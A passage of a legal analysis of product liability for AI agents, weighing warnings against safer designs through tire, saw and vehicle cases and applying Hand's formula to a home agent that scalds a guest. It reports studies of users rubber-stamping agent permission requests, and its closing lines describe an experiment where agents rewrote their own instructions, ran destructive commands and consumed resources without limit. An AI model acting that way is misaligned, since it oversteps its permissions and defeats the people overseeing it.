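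A prohibition is better evidence of foreseeability when it is specific. A usage policy that lists dozens of forbidden activities may show only that a cautious lawyer imagined them, while a specific instruction beside the automatic-approval switch shows that the company connected that setting with a particular danger. Under the federal rules of evidence, which many states follow in substance, a plaintiff generally cannot use a precaution that the company adopted after the accident, such as a new warning, to prove negligence or a product defect.

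Writing fewer rules would not help companies, because a company that says nothing about a foreseeable danger can face a claim for failure to warn. An injured person can also prove foreseeability without any document from the company, because courts ask what a reasonable company should have expected.

### What people do with rules

Very few people read online terms. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The study's strength is that it recorded what people did instead of asking them, but it is old, and it covers software shoppers, not people setting up an agent that will control their heating or their bank account.

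Experiments have produced similar results. For Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, 543 undergraduates considered joining a social network that the researchers had invented. Its terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child, according to Sovern's post on a consumer-law blog. The researchers report that 98 percent missed the planted clauses. They repeated the experiment in 2022 with 500 people aged 50 and over, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*. The new terms demanded a kidney or other body part, and 83.4 percent accepted. York University's *Service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022) reports that 77.6 percent agreed to the privacy policy without opening it.

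Students signing up for an invented website had little reason to be careful, and some participants may have noticed the absurd clause and assumed no court would enforce it. People describe themselves as more diligent than they are. In a survey by the legal-information company FindLaw, 46 percent of online shoppers said they read most or every word of such agreements, which is hard to reconcile with the tracked browsing.

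In the running example, this evidence matters most if the deployer put the approval rule only in its terms of use. The deployer could then hardly claim to have expected owners to know the rule, let alone follow it. The evidence shows much less about an instruction that appears on screen when the owner goes to use the switch.

Research on computer warnings is more useful for agents than research on product labels, because agents and computer warnings both interrupt people repeatedly, while a person may read the label on a ladder once and use the ladder for years. Several of the studies described below cite earlier findings that people pay less attention to a warning each time it reappears. Even for physical products, a single obedience rate would not settle much about foreseeability. In *Hernandez*, most adults evidently kept lighters away from children, and the few exceptions were still foreseeable.

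### What people do with approval requests

The best evidence about agents comes from programmers, who have approved and rejected agents' requests in large numbers. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of its permission requests, up from an earlier company figure of 93 percent. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, since an attentive person would approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they do object when they have something substantial to consider.

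To find out whether people would notice a bad request, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

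This is strong evidence that approving things all day dulls attention, but the exact rate may not be typical. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, though knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that human review works badly, because it was promoting an automated check to replace the approval requests. The study could still help an injured person, since a company that has published such a result cannot easily defend itself by saying it relied on users to review each step.

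Many users stop reviewing requests altogether. Another Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share rises to more than 40 percent with experience, according to the summary in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces part of the study, includes Anthropic's caution that some of the rise may come from people adjusting the product to the way they had always wanted to work. Under either explanation, a sizable minority of customers turns approvals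 off, so a court would not need to choose between them.

Independent researchers have found similar behavior. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 programmers in August and September 2026, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share for any single type ranged from 21 percent, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36 percent, for using the internet or connected tools. Programmers who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote were hardly more careful about the actions. Of these programmers, 61 percent often approved some type without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others.

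More worryingly for a company that relies on warnings, respondents who knew about the danger were not more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review than the rest, for six of the seven types of action. These results don't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, not a representative sample, and the researchers treat the associations as exploratory.

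Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved them by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, but 77 percent said they looked harder at requests to write or delete data or to gain extra privileges. These too are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the share who have become less careful is higher. They also describe another researcher's experiment, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. In most cases where the agent went beyond its authority, a person had explicitly approved the action.

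The interviews help explain this behavior. One practitioner objected that an agent asking for a click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle users' files, traces 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those reports, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request did not explain what would happen, for instance because it showed only a short command that would run a long hidden script. Because the study started from reports of trouble, it cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm, but it does show that such harm has happened and that users had understandable reasons for what they did.

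The percentages for programmers may not apply to homeowners. The home agent may ask for approval only twice a week, so its owner may not tire of the requests. But a programmer can often recognize a dangerous command, whereas a homeowner may see a request to set the tank to 65 degrees Celsius and not know that water at that temperature burns skin in seconds. The deployer's records would be better evidence than these studies, and the guest's lawyer should ask for them. The records would show how many owners had switched on automatic approval, and perhaps how quickly the others pressed "approve".

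AI companies also publish reports on accounts they have closed for fraud, hacking or propaganda. These reports help show that deliberate crime by users is foreseeable, but they contain little about users who just don't bother to check.

Jurors must judge a company by what it knew or should have known when it acted. Anthropic's figures from August 2026 would therefore count for less against a deployer that designed and sold its agent a year earlier, but for more if the deployer kept updating the agent after the figures appeared. Even the earlier deployer would have to explain why it overlooked years of research on people who click through warnings.

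## When a warning is enough and when a safer design is required

If a jury finds that the deployer should have expected some owners to stop checking the agent's requests, the deployer can still argue that it warned them not to. American courts disagree about how much a warning protects the seller. In some states, a clear warning protects the seller of a product that would have been safe if the user had obeyed it. In others, a seller that could reasonably have removed the danger must do so, and the warning is only one factor for the jury to consider.

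### The two comments

Both positions come from the American Law Institute's Restatements, which collect in one text the rules that judges in fifty states have worked out separately. Keating (2024), in *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?*, describes them as claiming to present the law as it is, changed a little by tidying it up. A Restatement is not legislation, so it governs a case only if the state's courts adopt it, and they may adopt one part and reject another. The Institute prints lettered explanatory comments below each rule, with invented examples and notes on the cases and articles behind them.

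Comment j to section 402A of the second Restatement, the 1965 text on strict liability, lets a seller who has given a warning assume "that it will be read and heeded". Under the comment, a product that is safe when people follow the warning is neither defective nor unreasonably dangerous. Read literally, this would let the deployer of the home agent win with one sentence in the setup instructions telling the owner to check every change to the water heater. Because the agent is safe if the owner does this, it would not be defective.

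Under comment *l* to section 2 of the third Restatement (1998), a seller that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so when a warning would leave "a significant residuum" of that risk. A warning may fail because it does not reach the people who use the product, because they are inattentive, or because they have too little reason to obey it. If no safer design is reasonably available, an adequate warning is normally enough.

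Comment l gives the example of a garbage truck. A worker jumps onto the back step while the truck is moving, loses his balance, and catches his foot between the blade and the compaction chamber. There is a warning beside him in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. He can still claim that the truck needed a guard, because a warning cannot stop a person from slipping.

The drafters called the wording of comment j "unfortunate" and cited, among its critics, a 1994 article by the law professor Howard Latin, *Good Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations*. The article draws on the work of cognitive theorists to argue that warnings should supplement a reasonably safe design, not replace it. The home agent's instruction, for example, works only if the owner sees it, understands it, remembers it months later when a request appears during dinner, and realizes that it applies to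 that request. A well-meaning person can fail at any of these steps, and better wording helps with only some of them. The studies of programmers who approve their agents' requests without reading them also support this argument.

The argument is less persuasive when a person reads a rule, understands it, and decides it is a nuisance. That person has made a choice, although comment l also lists lack of motivation among the reasons warnings fail.

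Texas courts have kept half of comment j because it helps injured people. Someone who sues over a missing warning has to show that a proper one would have prevented the injury, and few people can prove how they would have reacted to a label that did not exist. Texas courts therefore presume that the person would have heeded the warning, even though they accept that people often ignore warnings, and let the seller try to prove otherwise. A scalded owner in Texas could argue that a better warning would have worked and, in the alternative, that no warning was enough.

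### The exploding tire

The leading decision for the safer-design rule is the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was inflating a 16-inch Goodrich tire on a wheel rim when the tire exploded and the wheel struck his head. Goodrich had put a prominent yellow and red label on the tire, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air by an exploding tire. The label warned mechanics never to mount a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim, because the tire would pass over the edge of the rim but burst when they tried to seat it. It also warned them never to inflate a tire lying on the floor or lean over it, and instructed them to secure the tire with a mounting machine, safety cage or vehicle axle and to use an extension hose. Martinez had mounted the tire on a 16.5-inch rim, had not secured it, had no extension hose, and was leaning over it.

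The worker did not know that the tire and rim were different sizes. He assumed the rim was 16 inches because a 16-inch tire had just come off it. The rim's maker had marked the size in small letters on the inner side, and the wheel was dirty. A co-worker testified that the shop's mounting machine was broken and that he had repeatedly asked for repairs, though their employer testified that the machine could still have held the tire. Nobody produced evidence that the shop had a safety cage or an extension hose.

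Martinez based his case on the bead, the wire-reinforced edge that holds a tire to its rim, and did not criticize the label. Goodrich made this bead from a ribbon of parallel wires joined at a splice, and the wires could break if the splice was the last part to settle onto the rim. Firestone had described the weakness in a patent application in 1955. The alternative was a bead wound by computer from a single thicker wire, with no such splice. Goodyear had used one in some tires since 1977, Yokohama since 1981, and General Tire since 1982 in tires of the same construction as Martinez's. Goodrich adopted it for another line in 1991, a year after it made his tire. According to Goodrich's own expert, the old bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch on the wrong rim, and the new one would hold to at least 130.

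Goodrich also knew about the accidents. In 1976 the testing department of one of the companies that later merged to form Goodrich deliberately burst a mismatched tire, and recorded that it did so to develop evidence for lawsuits over broken beads. By the trial, Goodrich had faced 34 other lawsuits over mismatched tires.

The jury found Goodrich 100 percent responsible for the injury. It cleared Martinez of negligence and found no defect in the rim, whose maker and designer had already settled. It awarded $5.5 million in actual damages and $11.5 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced both sums to reflect the settlement and an earlier agreement between the parties. A court of appeals then struck the punitive damages because it found no evidence of gross negligence. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the remaining award by five votes to four.

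The majority rejected comment j and endorsed comment l. It reasoned that people often fail to follow basic instructions, so a warning cannot settle whether a product is safe enough. A Goodrich engineer had agreed at trial that design matters more than warnings, because people may not see a warning but always encounter the design. The majority said warnings were still relevant, and that a jury should weigh them along with the size of the risk, the cost of an alternative design and any new dangers that design would create. Goodrich had argued that a stronger bead would only postpone the explosion until the vehicle was on the road, but its own expert had never heard of anyone hurt that way in 25 years in the industry.

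Justice Nathan Hecht, dissenting, agreed that comment j was wrong and that comment l was about right. He objected that the majority relied on comment l's last sentence, that warnings do not replace a safe design, and gave too little attention to the condition in its first, that a safer design is mandatory only if the warning leaves a significant risk. On his reading, a court should compare the redesigned tire with the existing tire and its label, not with the existing tire alone.

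Hecht thought Goodrich should have won on that comparison. Manufacturers had sold thousands of tires with such labels and more than thirty million 16.5-inch wheels, yet only one other person had claimed to be hurt while fitting a labeled tire to the wrong wheel. A mechanic who obeyed the label ran no risk, while the stronger bead only raised the pressure at which the tire would burst. Martinez had changed about a thousand tires, had seen the label, and admitted he knew not to lean over a tire while filling it. Unlike the worker on the garbage truck, he did not slip, and he could have stood to one side without any equipment.

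Hecht also worried about products that are safe only because people follow directions. He quoted a 1997 California decision about a household cleaner containing hydrofluoric acid, in which the court observed that power saws, garden pesticides and microwave ovens would all look intolerably dangerous if jurors had to ignore the products' instructions. He added the example of the aerosol can, which a maker could perhaps redesign not to explode in a fire. If makers must pay whenever a feasible change would have helped, careful customers will pay higher prices to compensate careless ones.

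The dissent seems right about the test but weaker on the facts. Martinez believed he was obeying the warning about rim sizes. One lawsuit is also a poor measure of the remaining risk, because some injured people don't sue. The majority conceded that the small number of reported accidents might persuade many juries, so the two sides disagreed mainly about whether a judge could take the decision away from the jury.

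Hecht's test would not necessarily help the deployer of a home agent. The risk that remains after a warning depends on how many people still do what it forbids, and a deployer can check that in its records. If a quarter of owners run the agent on automatic approval despite the instruction, the remaining risk is large by any standard, unless hot water from a wrongly set heater rarely hurts people.

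### The saw without its guards

A year later, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Maryland and nearby states, reached the opposite result over a power tool in *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation* (1999). Wilson Hood bought a Ryobi miter saw for carpentry at home. A metal guard covered the upper half of the blade, and a plastic guard covered the rest and slid back during a cut. The next day, Hood tried to cut a piece of wood about four inches high, but the guards kept the blade from passing all the way through. He took off the blade, unscrewed the guards, put the blade back and finished the cut. He kept sawing without the guards for about twenty minutes, until the blade flew off, severed part of his left thumb and cut his leg.

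In *Hood v. Ryobi North America, Inc.* (1998), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, the saw and its manual carried at least seven warnings against using it without the guards. Hood had read the manual and most of the labels. He argued that he had thought the guards were there to keep fingers and clothing off the blade, and that nobody had told him the blade could come loose without them. Ryobi knew that it could, because another customer had sued over the same kind of accident in the 1980s. Hood also pointed out that Sears sold a similar saw with a specific warning that the blade could come off.

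Hood lost in both courts without a trial. The appeals court held that a warning only has to be reasonable and does not have to describe every way an accident could happen. If makers add a line for each possible accident, the label becomes too long to read. Thousands of buyers had apparently left the guards on, and Hood could cite only one similar accident in fifteen years.

The design claim failed for a different reason. Hood argued that Ryobi should have expected some people to remove the guards, since running machinery without guards is a frequent violation of federal workplace-safety rules. The Fourth Circuit replied that Maryland does not require a manufacturer to predict that customers will violate clear and simple warnings, relying on a Maryland decision that had applied comment j. The trial judge had written that comment j "fatally undermines" the whole theory.

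### Why Martinez won and Hood lost

Maryland followed comment j and Texas had just refused to, and that difference was probably enough to decide Hood's case. But Maryland courts do not let every warning defeat a claim. In 1992, in *Klein v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.*, a Maryland court ruled that warnings about keeping fingers out of a saw's path were too vague to protect a seller that had left off the blade guard.

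Other states take a position in between. Gene Delaney was moving round hay bales with homemade forks on a front-end loader when a bale fell and crushed him. A label on the loader warned against handling such bales without a special clamp. In *Delaney v. Deere and Co* (2000), the Kansas Supreme Court rejected comment j's view that an adequate warning makes a product non-defective, but it also declined to adopt comment l. Kansas courts ask whether a product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, while comment l is part of a rule built around alternative designs. A clear warning does not bar a claim in Kansas, but it can weaken one, because a consumer who has read it expects the danger.

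Martinez also had much better evidence of a safer design than Hood did. Three rivals already sold tires with the other bead, and Goodrich's own witnesses said they would prefer it for someone they loved. Hood complained that his saw would run with its guards off, but the appeals court took him to be asking for a saw that worked equally well without them. The obvious alternative was a saw that would not start until the guards were back on. Without evidence that such a saw was practical, Hood might well have lost in Texas too, because Texas requires proof of a safer design.

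The Fourth Circuit itself explained the result mainly by what Hood had done. The judges partly accepted the criticism of comment j. "We are all afflicted with lapses of attention," the opinion reads, and a maker should not be able to replace reasonable safeguards with a label aimed at carelessness. But in their view Hood had acted deliberately, not carelessly, when he removed a safeguard and then used the saw in a condition that Ryobi had not sold. Under Maryland law, such a change defeats a design claim whether or not comment j applies.

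The distinction between inattention and choice is shaky, because Martinez deliberately leaned over the tire, and Hood misunderstood what the guards were for much as Martinez misunderstood the size of the rim. The distinction between an altered product and an unaltered one is firmer, because Martinez misused the tire as Goodrich sold it, while Hood took his saw apart. Since this reasoning does not depend on comment j, a person in Hood's position would have difficulty even in many, though not all, of the states that have abandoned it. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Affirmative defenses*, a later alteration protects a seller only if the alteration was not reasonably foreseeable.

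### Disabling a control and using a setting

An agent has no physical guard to unscrew, so lawyers will argue about what counts as removing a safeguard. Suppose first that the deployer ships the home agent with automatic approval switched on, and the manual tells the owner to approve each change personally. An owner who leaves the setting alone has altered nothing. The case resembles *Klein*, in which the saw came without a guard and the warnings told people to be careful.

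Now suppose the setting is off and the owner turns it on, as in the running example. The deployer will compare the owner with Hood, who also read a clear rule and took a deliberate step to finish a job faster. The comparison has some force because the Fourth Circuit relied heavily on Hood's deliberate steps. But Ryobi's saw had no switch for cutting without guards, whereas the deployer supplied the setting. The owner has therefore misused the product without altering it, as has a Claude Code user who skips permission requests outside an isolated environment. A judge who follows comment j might still rule for the deployer because the agent would have been safe if the owner had obeyed. Under comment l, a judge would ask why the deployer offered the setting for the water heater at all.

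An owner who writes a script that presses "approve" whenever a request appears, or who bypasses a temperature limit built into the heater's controller, is much more like Hood. The deployer offered neither option, and its defense is strongest here. The owner might reply that the agent sent so many requests that they became intolerable, much as Hood removed his guards because they prevented the cut. This argument failed in *Briney v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1986), in which a man who had taken the guard off a table saw blamed its design for making him do so. The federal appeals court for Michigan and neighboring states ruled against him because he knew the danger and accepted it, even if Sears could have foreseen what he did. The argument would be more likely to succeed under comment l, because a safeguard that many people disable leaves a significant risk, and a less irritating one may be the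 reasonable alternative.

*Hood* is also relevant to how much the deployer has to explain. The deployer would not have to predict that the agent might read about bacteria and overheat the tank, any more than Ryobi had to describe how a blade comes loose. But two of Ryobi's warnings mentioned serious injury. An instruction to approve every change to the water heater doesn't mention that hot water burns, so an owner who thinks the rule is about energy bills may see little harm in breaking it.

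The court's point about cluttered labels helps a deployer less than it first appears. A saw has one main danger, which a few decals can cover, but an agent connected to a heater, a bank account, the front door and an email inbox would need a warning for each. Fewer owners will read the warnings as the list grows, which is a reason to build the protection into the agent.

Comment j especially weakens the guest's position because it treats a product with a good warning as free of defects, which leaves nobody with a product claim, including people who never saw the warning. In *Simpson v. Standard Container Co.* (1987), the Maryland decision that the Fourth Circuit relied on, a gasoline can carried warnings to keep it away from children and out of living areas. Someone stored it in a basement, children playing with the gasoline started a fire that killed or injured them, and the claim against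 the can's maker failed. Comment l favors the guest. Some warnings fail because they do not reach the person at risk, and the deployer's instructions could never reach a houseguest turning on a tap.

### Statutes on ignored instructions

Some state legislatures have partly decided when a warning is enough. North Carolina's section 99B-4, *Knowledge or reasonable care*, protects the maker and the seller from any product-liability claim if someone used the product contrary to "express and adequate instructions or warnings" that the user knew about or should have known about. The instructions or warnings must have come with the product, or appeared on it or its packaging.

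*Products Liability* (UNC School of Government, 2010), North Carolina's model jury instruction on the defense that a user went against a product's instructions, puts the burden of proof on the seller. Instructions are adequate if they contain enough to let foreseeable users operate the product safely and are reasonably likely to reach those users and be understood. The defense can succeed even if the user never read them, because a diligent person would have. The forbidden use need only be one cause of the injury, so the seller can win even if a bad design was another cause.

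Martinez would probably have lost in North Carolina, because he had seen the label and accepted that it was adequate. The alternative bead would not have mattered. The North Carolina General Assembly's chapter *Products Liability* does let a claimant win by proving that the maker unreasonably failed to adopt a safer, feasible design, and it treats what users knew from warnings as one factor among several. But section 99B-4 of the same chapter can bar the claim even if the claimant proves this.

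Whether the owner's disobedience also bars the guest's claim depends on the word "user" in section 99B-4. The first of the section's three parts, on ignored instructions, requires only that "the user" knew or should have known of them. The second covers a user who knowingly uses a dangerous product and is hurt by it or hurts someone else with it. Only the last part, on carelessness, refers to "the claimant". The legislators presumably meant different things by the two words, and on that reading the owner's disobedience defeats the guest's claim.

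The official commentary partly supports this. According to a note in the UNC School of Government's *Products Liability* (1999), the model instruction on knowingly using a dangerous product, the user and the injured claimant may be different people, as when a user injures a third party. The instruction on ignored warnings, however, describes only a plaintiff who broke the rule himself, and neither instruction binds a court.

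A ruling on a neighboring section makes the outlook worse for the guest. In *Stark v. Ford Motor Co.* (2012), a car struck the concrete base of a light pole and a girl in the back seat was paralyzed. A jury found the design of her seat belt unreasonable, but it also found that someone had altered the belt. Evidence suggested that her father had put the shoulder strap behind her back. Section 99B-3 protects a maker when an alteration by "a party other than the manufacturer or seller" was a proximate cause of the injury. The North Carolina Supreme Court held that these words cover anyone, including a father whom nobody was suing at the time of trial, so the girl lost her claim against Ford. *Stark* concerned an altered product rather than ignored instructions, but a court that read section 99B-4 just as literally would reject the guest's claim.

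The guest cannot easily avoid this by suing for breach of an implied warranty, which is a promise the law adds to a sale. North Carolina lets a buyer's guest bring that claim directly against a manufacturer, but the same defenses apply. The better argument is that the deployer's instruction does not meet the statute's conditions. A rule that appears only in an online policy may not have been "delivered with" the agent, and an instruction to approve every change is hardly adequate if the agent's menu prompts the owner to stop approving changes.

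Arizona's statute uses nearly the same words as North Carolina's, but the result is very different. It protects the seller when "the proximate cause" of the accident was a use contrary to adequate instructions, and in 1987 the Arizona Supreme Court read that as the sole proximate cause. The court returned to the question in *Jimenez v. Sears, Roebuck and Co* (1995). Richard Jimenez was smoothing a weld with a new grinder when its disc shattered. He had worn a face shield, gloves and heavy clothing but not the protective apron the manual recommended, because a leather apron would have cost more than the grinder. Sears also accused him of turning the safety guard away from himself. The court held that misuse that merely contributed to an injury reduces the damages in proportion but does not bar the claim, because the legislature had since added misuse to the kinds of fault that juries divide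 between the parties.

Indiana gives the seller a complete defense, but only against misuse that the seller could not reasonably have expected. In *Campbell Hausfeld/Scott Fetzer Co. v. Johnson* (2018), Johnson used a small grinder to enlarge the headlight openings on a truck. He left off the safety guard that the instructions required, fitted a cutting disc rated for 19,000 revolutions per minute to a tool that spun at 25,000, and wore his ordinary glasses instead of safety glasses. The disc broke and he lost an eye. The Indiana Supreme Court thought the maker could perhaps have expected any one of these mistakes, but not all three together, and ruled against him without a trial. An Indiana appeals court later applied the decision to a worker who had not followed the safety manual for a wood-trimming machine, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Injured wood trimmer operator loses appeal against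 manufacturer*.

The reasoning in *Campbell Hausfeld* assumes that breaking three rules is much rarer than breaking one. If a tenth of users ignore each rule, and do so independently, only one in a thousand will ignore all three. But a person who skips one safety instruction is more likely to skip the next, and if the same tenth ignores all three, breaking all three is as common as breaking one. The decision also gives makers a reason to write more rules, since each is another that the user may have broken, and the added rules make labels unreadable.

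For the home agent, Indiana's law is more favorable to the injured person than North Carolina's. If the owner ignored only the approval rule, the deployer could have expected it, so the jury would divide the blame and the claim would survive. The deployer would have a stronger defense if the owner had also ignored instructions to set a maximum temperature and to fit a valve that mixes in cold water. Indiana's law is also clearer about the guest. It covers misuse "by the claimant or any other person", so the guest loses along with the owner if the deployer could not reasonably have expected the owner's conduct.

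At least seven states have statutes on product misuse: North Carolina, Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Washington, Michigan and Colorado. Iowa and Washington include misuse in the fault that a jury divides, while Michigan and Colorado protect makers against misuse they could not reasonably have foreseen. Of the seven, only North Carolina bars the whole claim for disobeying an adequate instruction even when the maker expected the disobedience and the product's design was also to blame. In *Campbell Hausfeld*, the Indiana Supreme Court quoted a 1988 legal survey which found that most jurisdictions treat misuse as a complete bar. But that survey does not show that most states have a law like North Carolina's, and the Arizona Supreme Court had already noted that the survey did not squarely address the division of fault.

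## Whether a safer design for the agent was available

If the deployer's warning does not defeat a guest's claim, the guest must still show that the agent's design was defective. In most states, the guest must identify a safer design, such as a maximum water temperature that the agent cannot exceed, and persuade a jury that the deployer should have used it. The jury usually weighs the danger that the safer design would have removed against the cost of that design. In some states, the jury may also consider how safe an ordinary consumer would have expected the product to be.

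### The barge and the loader

The federal appeals judge Learned Hand (1947) expressed this weighing as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. The case arose from a wartime accident in New York Harbor, in which six barges broke loose from a pier and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them, the Anna C. Tugs with pumps were close enough to keep it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The Anna C sank with its cargo of flour.

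To decide whether the barge's owner had been careless, Hand considered the probability that a barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when B is less than P times L. In a crowded harbor, keeping an attendant aboard during working hours was worth the burden, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

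Hand did not think the formula could produce a general rule, because the danger changes with the weather and the traffic. He also applied it to the party that had lost its own barge, so the formula can measure a homeowner's care as well as a company's.

Product law has its own version, the risk-utility test. Ray Barker was filling in for the regular driver of a high-lift loader on a sloping building site. When the load seemed to tip, he jumped off and was hit by falling lumber. He said the loader should have had seat belts, a roll bar and outriggers, the arms that steady a machine against the ground. The manufacturer blamed his inexperience and argued that seat belts would have made it harder to escape. The manufacturer won at trial, but the California Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had defined a defect too narrowly.

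Writing for that court in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, Tobriner (1978) listed what a jury may consider, including how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have brought. These are Hand's variables, with the burden split into parts. The main difference is that the jury judges the product, and does so with hindsight, so a maker that took every reasonable precaution can still lose.

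States disagree about who must prove all this. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Tobriner put this burden on the maker because it is the one that knows the technical facts. Texas's design-defect statute requires the claimant to prove that a safer design would probably have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk, was feasible when the product left the maker's control, and would not have substantially impaired the product's usefulness. In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, the law professors Henderson and Twerski defend the similar requirement they wrote into the 1998 Restatement, arguing that most American courts had already adopted it.

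### What an ordinary consumer expects

A California plaintiff can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The jury instruction on this consumer-expectations test, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), covers foreseeable misuse, as does its instruction on warnings. An owner's disregard of the approval rule would therefore not rule out the claim.

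The consumer expectations test suits simple failures. A woman thrown from her seat when a city bus turned sharply needed no expert to argue that the bus should have had a bar within reach. The test suits complicated products less well because, as Tobriner accepted, consumers may have no idea how safe such a product could be. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024), which defends the test, reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted it.

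The California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) shows how the test can fail for a new kind of product. Mallory Harcourt left the key fob in her four-day-old Tesla with a door open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, pressed the brake, shifted into gear and drove the car into her, breaking her leg and pelvis. The car had no start button because it turned on when the fob was inside. It had an optional setting that required a PIN to drive, but Harcourt had not read the manual and did not know about it.

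She chose to rely only on consumer expectations and lost. The court doubted that ordinary people have settled expectations about how a car should guard against a toddler in this situation, especially such an unusual car. The trial judge had said she "may be right" that the car was defective, but she had given up the risk-utility argument that might have proved it.

The scalded guest has a better case than Harcourt on this point. People who turn on a bathroom tap assume the water will not burn them within seconds. The deployer would reply that the case is about unfamiliar software with unusual settings, and a court could agree, so the guest's lawyer should argue both tests.

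### Missing safeguards that are not defects

The law may not require a safeguard even if it works well. In *Maywald v. Toyota* (Arizona Supreme Court, 2026), the driver of a 2019 Toyota 4Runner fell asleep, crossed the center line and hit Shawn and Tanya Maywald's vehicle. The couple argued that the 4Runner was defective because it had no system to alert a driver who drifts out of the lane. The court ruled against them in July, holding that a plaintiff must prove both that the product was defective and that the defect made it unreasonably dangerous.

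The court did not regard the missing alert as a defect because ordinary drivers know they have to stay awake. The law firm JSH's *Maywald v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2026) explains that Arizona juries must weigh the risks and benefits of the design as the maker sold it. Jurors may consider evidence about an alternative design, but they do not simply compare the two.

In Arizona, the deployer would describe a temperature limit as an extra feature that protects people from their own inattention. The guest has a good answer, because the 4Runner went where its sleeping driver let it go, while the home agent itself chose the dangerous temperature.

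California's highest court ruled on a related question in August 2026. Patients had accused the drug company Gilead of delaying a safer alternative to a drug that they did not claim was defective. Groban (2026), in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, wrote that any product claim requires proof of a defect, whether in negligence or strict liability. The guest therefore cannot win merely by showing that the deployer was working on a safer agent. But Gilead's alternative had not completed large-scale human testing or received approval, according to Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers*. A deployer that had a working temperature limit and left it out would be in a weaker position than Gilead.

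### The cost of a temperature limit

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 households use the home agent and 40,000 of them switch on automatic approval. Each of the 40,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a scald that causes a $1 million loss. The expected loss is 40,000 × 1/100,000 × $1,000,000 = $400,000 a year, or $10 for each household on automatic approval.

The deployer could repeat its warning until 10,000 of these households turned approvals back on. That would reduce the expected loss from $400,000 to $300,000 a year, so repeating the warning is justified if it costs less than $100,000 a year. Or the deployer could build a fixed maximum temperature into the heater's controller. Suppose this prevents 90 percent of the scalds and costs $150,000 a year, including the inconvenience to owners who want hotter water. The limit would save $360,000 a year, which is more than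 it costs, so under Hand's formula the deployer should have installed it.

Taking one precaution changes the value of the other. If the deployer has already repeated the warning, the limit still saves $270,000 and is worth installing. If the deployer installs the limit first, only $40,000 of expected loss remains, and the warning saves $10,000 of it.

The limit saves more than it costs if 40,000 × P × $1,000,000 × 0.9 is more than $150,000, which requires a probability P above about 1 in 240,000.

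Accident records may not be enough to tell which side of that line the agent is on. At 1 in 100,000, the deployer should expect two scalds in five years, but would have about a one in seven chance of seeing none. At 1 in 240,000, it should expect slightly less than one scald over the same period. If the jury cannot tell which figure is right, the party with the burden of proof loses, which would be the deployer in California and the guest in Texas.

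### Safeguards that limit what the agent can do

A fixed temperature is one of several safeguards that restrict an agent regardless of what it or its user decides. Another is narrow permissions, which give the agent only the access its task requires. For example, the home agent could be allowed to read invoices but not pay them.

In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, each agent ran on a virtual machine isolated from the researchers' own computers. Within that machine, it had broad permissions and could even rewrite its own operating instructions. Agents ran destructive commands and used up computing resources without limit. Because all the agents had these broad permissions, the experiment does not show how much harm narrower ones would have prevented.

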